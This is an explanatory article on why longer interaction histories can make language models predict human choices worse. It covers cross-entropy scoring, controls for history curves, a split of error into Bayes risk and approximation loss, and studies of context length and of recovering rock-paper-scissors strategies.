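# Why longer interaction histories can make language models predict worse

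## Cross-entropy, context and interaction history

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Choices, moves and answers can be written as text, so researchers also use these models to forecast behaviour, such as which option a participant in an experiment will pick or what a player will do in the next round. The model receives an interaction history, which is a record of what the person did earlier, and returns probabilities for what the person will do next. In many experiments the forecasts stay just as poor when the history is longer, and in some they get worse, even though a longer history contains more evidence about the person.

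A participant in an experiment might choose repeatedly between two slot machines, one that pays out 80% of the time and one that pays out 20%, with the rates swapping without warning after trial 50. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) describes how to turn such a session into a prediction problem. The prompt for the first trial contains only the instructions and the first stimulus. After each trial, the researchers append the choice and the feedback, so the prompt for trial 60 contains 59 choices and 59 outcomes. The model might then assign a probability of 0.8 to machine 1 and 0.2 to machine 2, and its score depends on the probability it assigned to the machine the participant chose. One of the models they tested was Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) built by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million choices from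 160 psychological experiments.

### Tokens, context windows and kinds of model

Language models work on tokens, which are chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary. OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on English web text. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can take in at once, and the model can't use anything beyond it to make a prediction. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, used the Centaur data, in which a single participant's session has a median length of 4,183 tokens and a maximum of 44,599. A window of 32,768 tokens cut off 2.5% of the trials, and a window of 4,096 cut off 39.6%. Many newer models accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, so truncation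 is unlikely to be the reason when a history fails to help them.

A model can learn to predict a person better through training or through in-context learning. Training changes its weights, the numbers inside the network, and is how Centaur was made. In-context learning adapts the model to the examples in its prompt without changing the weights, and the adaptation lasts only as long as the prompt does. Researchers still disagree about what happens inside the network during in-context learning. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, summarize the competing explanations, including implicit Bayesian inference and the retrieval of tasks learned in training. They also cite evidence that examples help even when their labels are wrong. So an example can help by showing what an answer looks like, even if it reveals nothing about the person.

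A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and act as an assistant, usually with example answers and human preference judgements. This difference affects how well a model predicts people's decisions. In *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026) compared 120 pairs of open-weight models, each a base model and its post-trained version, on predicting 10,050 human decisions in repeated games. In the first round of the bargaining games, when there was no history, the post-trained model predicted better in 61 pairs and the base model in 32. From the second round on, the base model predicted better in 82 pairs and the post-trained model in 4.

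### Scoring a forecast

Cross-entropy is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to what actually happened:

H = −(1/N) Σ log₂ p(xᵢ | hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the i-th choice, hᵢ is the history that precedes it in the prompt, and N is the number of choices to predict. Lower cross-entropy means better predictions. If the participant picks machine 1 and the model had given it a probability of 0.8, the loss for that choice is −log₂ 0.8, or 0.32 bits. If the model had given it 0.05, the loss would be 4.32 bits. A model that made one forecast of each kind would average 2.32 bits.

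Perplexity expresses the same quantity as 2 to the power H. For these two forecasts it is 5, so the model did as badly as if it had spread its probability evenly over five options, although the participant had only two. Chance level in a task with k options is log₂ k bits, or 1 bit for two options. Many papers use natural logarithms and report nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). On participants who were not in Centaur's training data, Binz and colleagues report 0.58 nats for Llama before the extra training, 0.44 after it, and 0.56 for psychologists' models of each task. A score of 0.58 nats means that the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the actual choices was 0.56, and 0.44 nats means that it was 0.64.

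Accuracy is a cruder measure because it counts how often the model's top choice was right and ignores how much probability the model gave it. Suppose two models each pick the right machine in seven trials out of ten. The first always gives its top choice a probability of 0.8 and averages 0.92 bits, slightly better than the 1 bit for a coin toss. The second always gives its top choice 0.95 and averages 1.35 bits, clearly worse than a coin toss, because each of its three mistakes has a loss of 4.32 bits. If a longer history turned the first model into the second, accuracy would stay at 70% while cross-entropy rose.

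Correlation, which Shapira and colleagues used, has a similar limitation. Multiplying the distance of each of a model's probabilities from 0.5 by the same factor doesn't change their correlation with people's choices, but it can change the cross-entropy a great deal.

Cross-entropies from different studies are also hard to compare directly, because studies convert token probabilities into choice probabilities in different ways. Namazova and colleagues used the probability that the language model gave the participant's choice out of the full vocabulary, so any probability on words that are not answers raises the cross-entropy. Shapira and colleagues divided the probability of each permitted answer by the total for all permitted answers, and excluded model pairs in which either model put less than 80% of its probability on those answers on average. With the first method, error may drop steeply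 over the first few examples simply because they show the model the answer format, not because the model has learned about the person.

### The history curve

A history curve plots prediction error against the amount of history in the prompt, with the predicted items held fixed. Scheibner and colleagues plotted a similar curve for ordinary English. For four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, cross-entropy on web text kept falling slowly up to contexts of about 10,000 characters, while on poetry it seemed to level off. However, the predicted tokens differed between context lengths, and the results were averaged over tens of thousands of passages.

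A person's record is harder to interpret, because people learn, tire and change their minds. In a two-armed bandit task that Asano, Suganuma and colleagues (2026) ran for *Cross-Centaur*, participants' average regret (the gap between the best machine's average payout and what they got) fell from 1.31 on the first trial to 0.90 on the tenth. If later choices are more regular, they are easier to predict, and error will fall over the trials even for a model that ignores the history. In the slot-machine experiment above, error may jump after trial 50 for reasons unrelated to prompt length.

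The remedy is to predict the same block of target choices, say trials 181 to 200, several times, with the preceding 0, 10, 50 and 150 trials in the prompt. Every point on the curve must come from the same people. If participants with short records drop out as the history grows, the results for long histories describe a different group from the results for short ones. O'Connor and Andreas (2021), in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, faced a version of this problem in ordinary text, where the usual scoring method predicts most tokens from much less than the full context. They scored only a later stretch of each passage, so that the results reflected long contexts.

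### Controls

A longer history adds information about the person, but it also adds examples of the format and words on a particular topic, and it makes the context longer. Even a fair curve does not show which of these changed the error. Five controls help to separate them.

A no-history baseline can be made by removing the history at test time or by training a model without it, and the two can give different results. In *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) gave a frozen Qwen2.5-3B model a small trainable memory of each user's earlier articles and had it sort new articles into 15 categories. Accuracy was 79.4% with the user's own history, and blanking out the history at test time lowered it by 4.8 points. A second model, trained and tested without any history, came within 2.3 points of the first model's full accuracy, so about half of the apparent benefit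 came from taking away an input the first model had learned to rely on. O'Connor and Andreas built their method on this kind of comparison. Their measure, usable information, is the lowest cross-entropy a class of models can reach without the context minus the lowest it can reach with it. For example, a prompt containing a hashed (scrambled) password determines the password almost completely, but no efficient predictor can recover the password from the hash, so the usable information is zero.

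**Another person's history.** Replacing a user's history with a stranger's keeps the format and roughly the length but removes the information about that user. In the news task, a random swap lowered accuracy by 10.1 points. The swapped model also scored 7.9 points below the model that never had a history, so most of the gap was harm from the wrong record rather than a benefit of personalisation. A stranger's record also tends to cover different subjects, and the category labels of the six earlier articles, with no text, reproduced 86% of the gap. When Romanova and colleagues assembled artificial histories from other users' articles, matched on category and wording, the advantage of the real history shrank to 0.9 points. *Less Is Personal* (2026) applies the same stricter standard, using content-matched records from other users.

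Swapping in a stranger's record is also misleading without a no-record comparison. On social decision tasks, Asano and colleagues found that an untuned Qwen3-8B had a loss of 2.115 with a stranger's record and 1.756 with the participant's own, but only 1.630 with no record.

**Shuffled history.** Putting the same trials in a random order shows whether a model's predictions depend on sequence. Whether they should depends on the task. Oh and Gobet drew 50 random orders for each prediction in two experiments. In one, people picked the odd one out from unrelated triplets of objects. Order carried no information, so a good predictor should give the same answer each time. In the other, each offer of money now or later depended on the previous reply, so a good predictor should be sensitive to order. Their fine-tuned models behaved as they should in both experiments. Asano and colleagues use "shuffled"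 to mean something different, a condition that uses another participant's record.

To isolate the effect of length, researchers replace the history with irrelevant text of equal length, but the results depend heavily on the filler they choose. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports worse performance even when the filler is blank space or is hidden from the model's attention. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated the hidden-filler test alongside a visible one, on a task of retrieving a number from a long text. With Qwen2.5-1.5B at 32,000 tokens, visible neutral text raised the loss by 0.004 nats, while the same text raised it by 1.20 nats when hidden. Hiding tokens leaves long gaps in the numbering of positions, which do not occur in training. Blank space is also a problematic filler, since 4,096 tokens of it reduced the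 same model's accuracy on a set of exam questions from 59.1% to 36.0%. Visible neutral prose is the safer control, at least for retrieval.

A simple statistical estimator can show whether the record contains a usable pattern. If a participant chose machine 1 in 14 of 20 trials, a standard counting rule, (14 + 1)/(20 + 2), gives a probability of 0.68 that they will choose it on the next trial. If such a rule improves with more data and the language model does not, a lack of evidence cannot explain the model's failure to improve. Wang and colleagues found that a maximum-likelihood estimator identified every rock-paper-scissors strategy from records on which language models often failed. However, an estimator that doesn't suit the task can miss useful information. In the news experiment, a majority vote over a user's six earlier categories scored 43.6%, below the 47.6% from always naming the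 most common category, even though those six categories contained information that the model could use.

### Error that falls too slowly, stays flat or rises

The claim that more history "does not help" can refer to three different results. The examples below use invented cross-entropies, in bits, for a choice between two options.

| Choices in the prompt | 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
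| Simple estimator | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Model whose error falls too slowly | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Model whose error stays flat | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Model whose error rises | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 1.08 |

We can only tell that a model is improving slowly by comparing it with something else. The model in the second row improves at every step, but its distance from the estimator grows from 0.10 to 0.18 bits. The estimator here represents the best score that anyone could reach with that much history. *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs* (2025) formally separates this limit from the model's own shortfall.

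A flat curve could mean either that the first ten choices already contained all the useful information, in which case the estimator would level off too, or that the model is failing to use the rest. *APeB* (2026), a personalisation benchmark, reports that a user's own history gave better results than shuffled or altered ones, but that adding more of it brought limited benefit. It measures this by Hit@1, the share of cases in which the model's first choice was the right item, so cross-entropy could have moved in either direction. Small differences may also be noise, since accuracy fell from 74.5% to 73.5% when Romanova and colleagues repeated one training run with the same settings and random seed.

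Rising error is the stronger finding, because it means that deleting part of the history would improve the forecast. But it doesn't show whether the full history is worse than none or only worse than a shorter one. With 100 choices, the model in the last row predicts worse than with 10 but better than with none. With 1,000, it predicts worse than with none and worse than a coin toss. A study that tested only 0 and 10 choices would have found an improvement.

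## Why more history should lower prediction error, and how it can raise it

By the laws of probability, an ideal predictor does no worse on average when it sees more of a person's history, whatever that history contains. If error rises with history length in a fair comparison, the model is at fault, and explaining the rise means finding which of its faults can grow as the prompt gets longer.

### Why an ideal predictor cannot lose

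A predictor that has seen a person's last 100 choices can disregard 90 of them and make the forecast it would have made from ten. The best forecast from 100 choices is therefore at least as good as the best forecast from ten. In the notation of information theory,

H(X | h₁₀₀) ≤ H(X | h₁₀)

Here X is the next choice, h₁₀ and h₁₀₀ are the last ten and the last hundred choices, and H(X | h) is the average uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains once h is known. The difference H(X | h₁₀) − H(X | h₁₀₀) is the information about X that the 90 older choices add, which can be zero but never negative.

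The inequality holds on average, but an individual history can still make a forecast worse. Suppose half of all people choose A 80% of the time and the other half choose it 20% of the time. With no history, the best forecast is 0.5 for each option, which has a log loss of 1 bit. If one earlier choice is known and it was A, the person prefers A with probability 0.8, so the probability of another A is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. But someone who prefers A still picks B 20% of the time, and after that B the best forecast gives A a probability of only 0.32. The expected loss for this person is then 1.426 bits, which is higher than with no history. After the more typical A, the expected loss is 0.774 bits. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur for this person gives 0.904 bits, which is better than 1.

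A new observation can also leave the predictor less certain than before. If the person chooses A and then B, the evidence cancels out and the ideal forecast goes back to 0.5. Averaged over everyone, though, the cost falls with each choice:

| Earlier choices seen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible cross-entropy (bits) | 1.000 | 0.904 | 0.855 | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.736 | 0.722 |

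The curve flattens at 0.722 bits because people's choices stay partly random even when their preference is known.

The statistician I. J. Good proved a more general version, for decisions of any kind, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967). If getting and using evidence takes no money, time or effort, someone who always takes the action with the highest expected utility should expect to do at least as well by looking at the evidence first. They can then choose a different action for each possible finding, or take the same action regardless. Good calculates this expected benefit from the decision-maker's own probabilities, so if those are badly wrong, looking at the evidence can make decisions worse. A language model has limited capacity to process a long record, and its implicit assumptions about people may be wrong, so Good's theorem doesn't guarantee that more history will improve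 its predictions.

### Splitting the error in two

Jingzhe Shi, Qinwei Ma and colleagues, in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, write a model's cross-entropy as the sum of the best possible score and the model's own shortfall:

H(P, Q_l) = H(P, P_l) + D_KL(P_l, Q_l)

- P is the true distribution of the next item, given everything that came before it.
- l is the amount of context the model can see.
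- P_l is the true distribution given only the last l items. An ideal predictor with that much context would output P_l.
- Q_l is the model's forecast from the same l items.
- H(P, Q_l) is the model's cross-entropy, which experiments measure.
- H(P, P_l) is the Bayes risk, the lowest cross-entropy that any predictor could reach with that context.
- D_KL(P_l, Q_l) is the approximation loss. It is the average of log(P_l/Q_l) over contexts and over what actually follows them, and it is zero only if the model's forecasts match P_l.

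The formula follows from splitting −log Q_l into −log P_l + log(P_l/Q_l) and averaging each part under P. P_l and Q_l depend only on the last l items, so averaging over everything earlier turns P into P_l, and the second part becomes the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

The Bayes risk never rises as l grows, so error rises exactly when the approximation loss grows by more than the Bayes risk falls. In the previous section's invented example, the model's cross-entropy rose from 0.90 to 1.08 bits between 10 and 1,000 choices, while the Bayes risk fell from 0.85 to 0.70 bits. The approximation loss therefore grew from 0.05 to 0.38 bits.

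Nobody knows the Bayes risk of real human behaviour, so researchers can't measure the two parts separately, but they can put a lower limit on the approximation loss. If a simple statistical estimator scores 0.75 bits and a language model scores 0.97 bits on the same choices, the Bayes risk is at most 0.75 bits, so the language model's approximation loss is at least 0.22 bits.

### Overconfidence and unused information

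A model can fall short of the Bayes risk by using too little of the evidence or by being too sure of what it infers. Return to the people who choose A either 80% or 20% of the time, and give a model a long record of each person. The best possible cross-entropy is 0.722 bits. Suppose the model looks only at the last choice and gives a probability of 0.95 to a repeat. People repeat their last choice 68% of the time, so the model's accuracy is 68%, up from 50% with no history. Its cross-entropy is

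−0.68 log₂ 0.95 − 0.32 log₂ 0.05 = 1.433 bits

With no history, the model could have scored a cross-entropy of 1 bit. The history raised both its accuracy and its cross-entropy, so a researcher who reported only one of them would miss the other effect.

Recalibrating the model to give a repeat a probability of 0.68, which is how often repeats occur, lowers its cross-entropy to 0.904 bits without changing its top choices or its accuracy.

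| | No history | Long history, 0.95 on a repeat | Long history, 0.68 on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| Bayes risk (bits) | 1.000 | 0.722 | 0.722 |
| Cost of overconfidence | 0 | 0.529 | 0 |
| Cost of unused information | 0 | 0.182 | 0.182 |
| Cross-entropy (bits) | 1.000 | 1.433 | 0.904 |

The remaining 0.182 bits comes from ignoring every choice but the last. Adjusting the model's confidence cannot remove it, because the model makes the same forecast for a person who chose A 80 times in 100 as for one who chose it 20 times, provided both chose A last. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) gives the general form of this split, in which the excess over the lowest possible loss is a calibration error plus the information about the outcome that is in the context but missing from the forecast.

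Overconfidence alone can make the history curve rise. A model might give a repeat a probability of 0.68 after one choice, then 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 as the record grows. If its accuracy stays at 68%, its cross-entropy climbs from 0.904 to 0.962, 1.166 and 1.433 bits. Once its confidence passes about 0.83, its cross-entropy is worse than that of a 50/50 guess. Researchers can test for this in a real experiment by fitting a correction to the model's probabilities at each history length, using one group of participants, and applying it to another group. If the corrected curve no longer rises, overconfidence was the cause.

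Base models have little overconfidence to correct on ordinary text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested 45 base checkpoints with up to 72 billion parameters, including models from the Pythia and Qwen families. They fitted corrections on some web texts and applied them to others, and log loss fell by less than 0.34% in every model. These small gains don't prove perfect calibration, since a more flexible correction might reduce the loss further. The test also didn't cover post-trained models or forecasts of human choices. But uniform overconfidence can't explain why base models predicted people better in Shapira and colleagues' comparison of 120 model pairs, because they measured correlation, which uniform overconfidence doesn't affect.

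### Optimal context length

Shi and colleagues argue that the approximation loss tends to grow with context. If the Bayes risk also falls more and more slowly, there may be an optimal context length, beyond which more text raises the error.

Their account of the Bayes risk starts from what they call intrinsic entropy, the amount of information in a well-trained network's internal representation of the context. They assume that intrinsic entropy increases with context length, that it approaches a finite limit, and that the information available about the next token is a linear function of it. The Bayes risk must then fall with context and eventually flatten. On web text, they found that the cross-entropy of Llama 3.1 models closely followed

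C₀ + C/l^γ

where C₀ is the floor that the loss approaches, C sets how much there is to gain from context, and γ sets how quickly the gain runs out. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) starts from a similar hypothesis, that the entropy of the next token falls as a power of context length.

The fit is weaker evidence about the Bayes risk than it may seem, because Shi and colleagues couldn't observe the Bayes risk of English and used the cross-entropy of strong models instead. This works only if those models have a small approximation loss at every length tested, but the case for an optimal length depends on that loss growing with length. The fit does show that total error kept falling for these models on this text.

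They base the approximation loss on research on scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and datasets grow. With D training tokens, they assume it equals a constant plus A(l)/D^α(l). The exponent α is inversely proportional to the number of dimensions needed to describe the contexts. Longer contexts can differ in more ways, so they need more dimensions and α is smaller. The same amount of training data then leaves a larger gap between the model and the ideal.

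To test this, Shi and colleagues trained small models with the GPT-2 design, cut from twelve layers to six, on 200 to 750 million tokens of web text. They trained a separate model for each combination of context length and dataset size. They used only documents longer than the longest context, so the additional text was always an earlier part of the same document. For each dataset size, validation loss reached a minimum at some context length and rose at longer ones. With more training data, the minimum moved to longer contexts.

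In *Information Abundance Paradox*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) found a similar U-shaped curve in larger models trained on far more data. They trained models of 20 to 750 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of long books and varied only the length of the training window. Loss on a set of language-modelling tests was lowest for windows of around 8,192 tokens. Their explanation, which differs from that of Shi and colleagues, is that when the answer to a prediction problem is often in the context, training puts less pressure on the model to store it in the weights, so the model is weaker when the context is missing. The tests supplied no context beyond each item, which is consistent with this explanation, but the length of the items may also have affected which window gave the lowest loss.

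Both experiments changed how the models were trained. A history curve describes a finished model given more or less text in its prompt, and Shi and colleagues have less direct evidence on that. They tested the post-trained versions of four Qwen3 models on RULER, a benchmark of artificial long-text tasks. The models had 4 to 32 billion parameters and ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They showed each model only the most recent part of an input of 8,000 or 16,000 tokens and varied how much it could see. On answering questions about documents, finding frequent words and finding common words, most of the models did best when they saw only part of the input. On variable tracking, which means following values through a chain of assignments, accuracy kept improving as more of the input became visible. On the common-words task, the larger models' accuracy peaked with more of the input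 visible than the smaller models' did, and the peak was less distinct.

They also tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a single paragraph hidden at a random place in a 16,000-token text. Accuracy rose until about 6,000 tokens were visible and then fell, even though the additional text contained the answers to more of the questions. This is good evidence that a fixed model can become less accurate when given more relevant text. But all these tests measured accuracy, so the decomposition of cross-entropy applies to them only by analogy. The models are also much weaker than the best of 2026, and the trend with model size suggests that stronger models would peak at longer context lengths.

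### Why the approximation loss need not outrun the benefit

Shi and colleagues reason that once a model is trained, the ideal forecast becomes more complex as context grows, and so harder for the fixed weights to match. That is plausible, but it doesn't imply that total error must rise, because a model with a long window could ignore the older text and behave exactly like one with a short window. Uzunoglu and colleagues use this fact in a proof about what a model must store in its weights.

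A model's approximation loss can grow with the history even if the model ignores the older text. In the A/B example, the model that looks only at the last choice has a cross-entropy of 1.433 bits whether the record contains one choice or a thousand, so its history curve is flat. Its approximation loss still rises from 0.529 bits after one choice, all of it from overconfidence, to 0.711 bits after a thousand, because the ideal predictor has learned the person's preference and the model has not. The approximation loss can therefore grow while the curve stays flat or even falls. The curve rises only if the added history makes the model's forecasts worse than they were without it, for example by distracting the model or raising its confidence. Experiments are needed to find out whether this happens.

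One of Shi and colleagues' experiments shows that the approximation loss can stay tiny as context grows. They made artificial data in which each answer depended on whether two particular bits in a sequence were equal, so they could calculate the Bayes risk exactly. The Bayes risk fell from 0.4643 nats with 17 visible bits to 0.0612 nats with 50. The loss of a network trained on ten million examples stayed within 0.0005 nats of the Bayes risk at all nine reported lengths, and the gap showed no sign of growing. In a related experiment with more than 500 bits and limited training data, there was again an optimal context length, which increased with the amount of data. The approximation loss therefore seems to depend heavily on how well training prepared the model for long contexts. Few models have had much training on long records of one person's choices.

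### Learners that get worse with more data

A model that predicts a person from their record is doing statistical estimation, and some well-understood statistical learners get worse as they receive more data. Many of these cases involve misspecification, meaning that the true process is not among the learner's candidates.

Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated a learner that wrongly assumed the noise in its data was equally large everywhere. A coin toss decided how to generate each data point. On heads, x was a random number between −1 and 1, and y was noise around zero. On tails, x and y were both exactly zero. The best prediction of y was therefore always zero. The learner used Bayes' rule to update its beliefs over polynomial curves of up to degree 50. A flat line at zero was one of these curves and had a substantial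 prior probability, but as data accumulated, the learner shifted its belief towards more and more complicated curves and predicted poorly. When the data were changed so that the noise really was equal everywhere, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well. Giving each observation less weight also fixed the problem, in one illustration by raising its likelihood to a power of about 0.4.

In this example, the misspecified Bayesian learner's squared error rises as data grow, but its cross-entropy is still good because its forecast blends many curves and can beat the best single candidate. The overconfident model in the A/B example instead had better accuracy but worse cross-entropy.

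More data can also raise log loss. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (Loog, Viering and Mey, 2019) studies learners that choose whatever fits the observed data best. One of them estimates the spread of a bell curve whose centre is fixed at zero. For every sample size, there is a data source for which one more observation raises this learner's expected log loss. The expectation averages over all possible samples, so the increase is not due to an unlucky sample.

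The mechanism depends on a rare, extreme value. Suppose nearly every observation is 0.1, but a very rare one is 1. A sample that contains the rare value makes the learner overestimate the spread, which worsens its forecasts of the common value. In a sample of two, one rare value adds 1.47 nats to the loss on the common value. In a sample of ten it adds only 0.74 nats, because the other nine observations dilute its effect, but the sample is five times as likely to contain the rare value. Multiplying the added loss by the sample size gives 2.9 for two observations and 7.4 for ten, so the expected loss is higher with ten. With these values, the expected loss eventually stops rising as the sample grows, and a more extreme rare value would keep it rising up to a larger sample size.

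Loog and colleagues prove, however, that if the learner knows the spread and estimates the centre, its expected log loss never rises as it sees more data, provided the data stay within fixed limits. These results show that a sensible method doesn't always improve with more data from the same source, though they don't show that a language model reading a record of choices behaves like either kind of learner.

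### Longer contexts in ordinary text

Longer context usually helps language models predict the kind of text they are trained on. In *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language*, Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy (2026) measured this while keeping the predicted passages fixed, unlike the study of English by Scheibner and colleagues. They chose positions in each of 500 historical books and 500 scientific documents, then scored the next 32 tokens with different amounts of preceding text. They used two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen3.5 base models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They doubled the context repeatedly until it was about 4,000 times its starting length. Average loss fell at every doubling in all four models and showed no sign of levelling off.

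The benefit of each doubling of context length fell as a power of that length, with exponents between 0.27 and 0.38, so each doubling helped about 17% to 23% less than the one before. The effect of context was also small compared with the differences between passages, so a comparison that used different passages at different context lengths could easily hide the effect or make it appear reversed.

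Any growth in the approximation loss was smaller than the fall in the Bayes risk at every step. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues partially checked the approximation loss itself by comparing the average loss of two or three similar models with the loss of their pooled forecast. The difference measures how much the models disagree. It is one component of their average approximation loss, and researchers can calculate it without knowing the Bayes risk. For three pairs of Qwen base models on passages from books, disagreement fell steeply over the first few tokens of context and then changed little up to 32,768 tokens. In one family of models trained on web text, disagreement rose slightly with context. This measure excludes errors that the models share, so the total approximation loss could still have grown.

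How far this applies to people's choices depends on what a model can learn from the distant past. Fathi (2026), in *How Far Back Should a Transformer Look?*, trained a separate small model on melodies for each context length and had them all predict the same notes. On folk tunes, extending the context from 6 to 336 tokens cut the loss by 71%. Most of the gain came from copying earlier passages in the tune, and a simple copying rule recovered 94% of it. On recorded piano performances, which contain far fewer exact repeats, the loss fell by only 9%, and most of the improvement came within the first 96 tokens. A person's past choices may contain little that a model can copy and may reveal only a tendency, which the model has to estimate.

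Fathi had earlier concluded that context beyond 16 tokens brought no further benefit, but this turned out to be wrong. The melodies contained plenty of usable information. The curve was flat partly because the earlier model averaged over all positions in its context, so it could not directly pick out a particular distant passage.

### What happens when a history is cut short

Researchers usually make a history curve by taking a trained model and removing the older part of each record. This shows how much history that model uses. Training a separate model for each history length, as Fathi did, shows how much history helps once a model has adapted to that length. The results can differ because a shortened prompt may be unlike anything in the first model's training data.

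Some models predict very badly on very short inputs. Shi and colleagues found that RecurrentGemma-9B had a cross-entropy above 5 nats at the shortest contexts, far worse than two other models of similar size, although it was close to them at longer ones. They left those points out of their analysis. In *Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Shim (2025) measured the entropy of models' forecasts, or how spread out they were, given only three consecutive tokens from the opening pages of a book. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, had an entropy between 11.2 and 11.6 bits, about twice that of two models with around 8 billion. After 600 tokens it had the lowest entropy of the three. Entropy doesn't measure error, but it's unlikely that the largest model was the worst at predicting English in general. A fragment with nothing before it was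 probably an unusual input for it.

Training on informative context can create a similar dependence. Uzunoglu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on exam questions, each paired with eight documents. Models trained with more documents from the question's subject did better on test questions that came with helpful documents, but worse on test questions that came with none. A model fine-tuned on long records of people's choices could have the same weakness when the record is missing. The news-sorting model from the previous section lost accuracy in this way when Romanova and colleagues blanked out its history.

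In all these cases, removing context makes forecasts from short histories worse than they need to be, so longer histories seem more helpful than they are. This could hide a rise in error with longer histories, but it could not cause one.

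## Recovering a known strategy from a record of play

Artificial players give the cleanest test of whether a language model learns from a longer history, because the experimenter wrote the rule behind their moves. The experimenter can use that rule to calculate the Bayes risk, which isn't possible for human players, and measure how far a model's error exceeds it.

In rock-paper-scissors, anyone who has worked out that a player always copies the opponent's last move can predict that player perfectly, so the lowest possible cross-entropy is zero. If a player instead chooses independently each round, picking rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the lowest possible cross-entropy is 1.5 bits per move. Assigning equal probability to all three moves has a cross-entropy of 1.58 bits, so even perfect knowledge of the second player's strategy improves predictions by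 only about 0.08 bits per move.

### Naming the player

Wang and colleagues used both kinds of player. Sixteen of their candidate strategies had fixed frequencies. Three of these each repeated a single move, and the rest drew each move from a set mix, such as 50% rock, 25% paper and 25% scissors. Three other candidates reacted to the opponent's previous move: one copied it, one played the move that would have beaten it, and one played the move that would have lost to it. Each game had at most one reactive player.

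Each language model read a description of all 19 strategies and a line-by-line record of 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds, and then had to identify both players' strategies. Its instructions were to look for reactive patterns first and then count each player's moves. There were 150 games at each length, and all the records fitted comfortably in the models' context windows.

The study tested seven configurations: GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini (both at low reasoning effort), GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-8B, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash with step-by-step reasoning ("DeepSeek Reasoner") and without it ("DeepSeek Chat"). All seven were worse at naming fixed-frequency players from 1,000 rounds than from 100, and nearly all were worse at naming reactive players too. For two of the models, the researchers also laid out the rounds as a table to check whether the format was causing the decline.

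| Correct identifications (%) | Fixed frequency, 100 rounds | Fixed frequency, 1,000 rounds | Reactive, 100 rounds | Reactive, 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, plain record | 72.0 | 30.0 | 58.0 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5-mini, table | 98.0 | 46.0 | 29.0 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4.1, plain record | 87.3 | 66.0 | 70.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-4.1, table | 87.0 | 54.0 | 61.0 | 56.0 |

The table layout raised GPT-5-mini's score to 98% on fixed-frequency players in short games but halved its score on reactive ones. In every row, accuracy fell as games got longer, for both kinds of player.

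The stronger models had subtler problems. DeepSeek Reasoner recognised about as many reactive players from 1,000 rounds (78%) as from 100 (82%), but when it named a reactive strategy, it was right only 68% of the time at 1,000 rounds, compared with every time at 100. GPT-5 recognised 92% of reactive players at 100 rounds, 70% at 500 and 80% at 1,000.

Misidentifying a player's strategy can barely affect predictions or make them much worse. Mistaking a 50/25/25 player for a 50/33/17 player adds only 0.04 bits per move to the cross-entropy. But if a copier faces a 50/25/25 opponent, the copier's moves have the same frequencies, and a forecaster who treats them as random draws has a cross-entropy of 1.5 bits per move instead of zero.

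The forecasting errors that Wang and colleagues report are therefore a useful supplement. They turned each model's move counts into proportions and measured how far these were from the player's true mix, using total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences). If the true mix is 50/25/25 and the model's counts imply 40/30/30, the distance is 0.10. They also converted the proportions into probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss, and calculated a Brier score, the sum of the squared errors in those three probabilities.

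With longer records, both errors grew mainly in the weaker models, DeepSeek Chat and GPT-5-mini, while GPT-5 and DeepSeek Reasoner were steadier. If moves are independent draws, an exact tally of 1,000 rounds should have about a third the error of a tally of 100. The error scores depend on the models' counts, though, so they don't show what probability a model would have given the next move.

### Was the comparison with the estimator fair?

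A maximum-likelihood estimator, which picks the candidate strategy under which the record is most probable, scored 100% at every record length. The estimator was given the form of every candidate, but this gave it no advantage over the models, which had the same list in their prompts.

Its real advantage was exact arithmetic. The models had no code tool, so they had to tally up to 2,000 moves by reading them. A model that could run code could do the same job in a few lines. The results therefore apply to models reading a record unaided. GPT-5 might also have done better at a higher reasoning setting.

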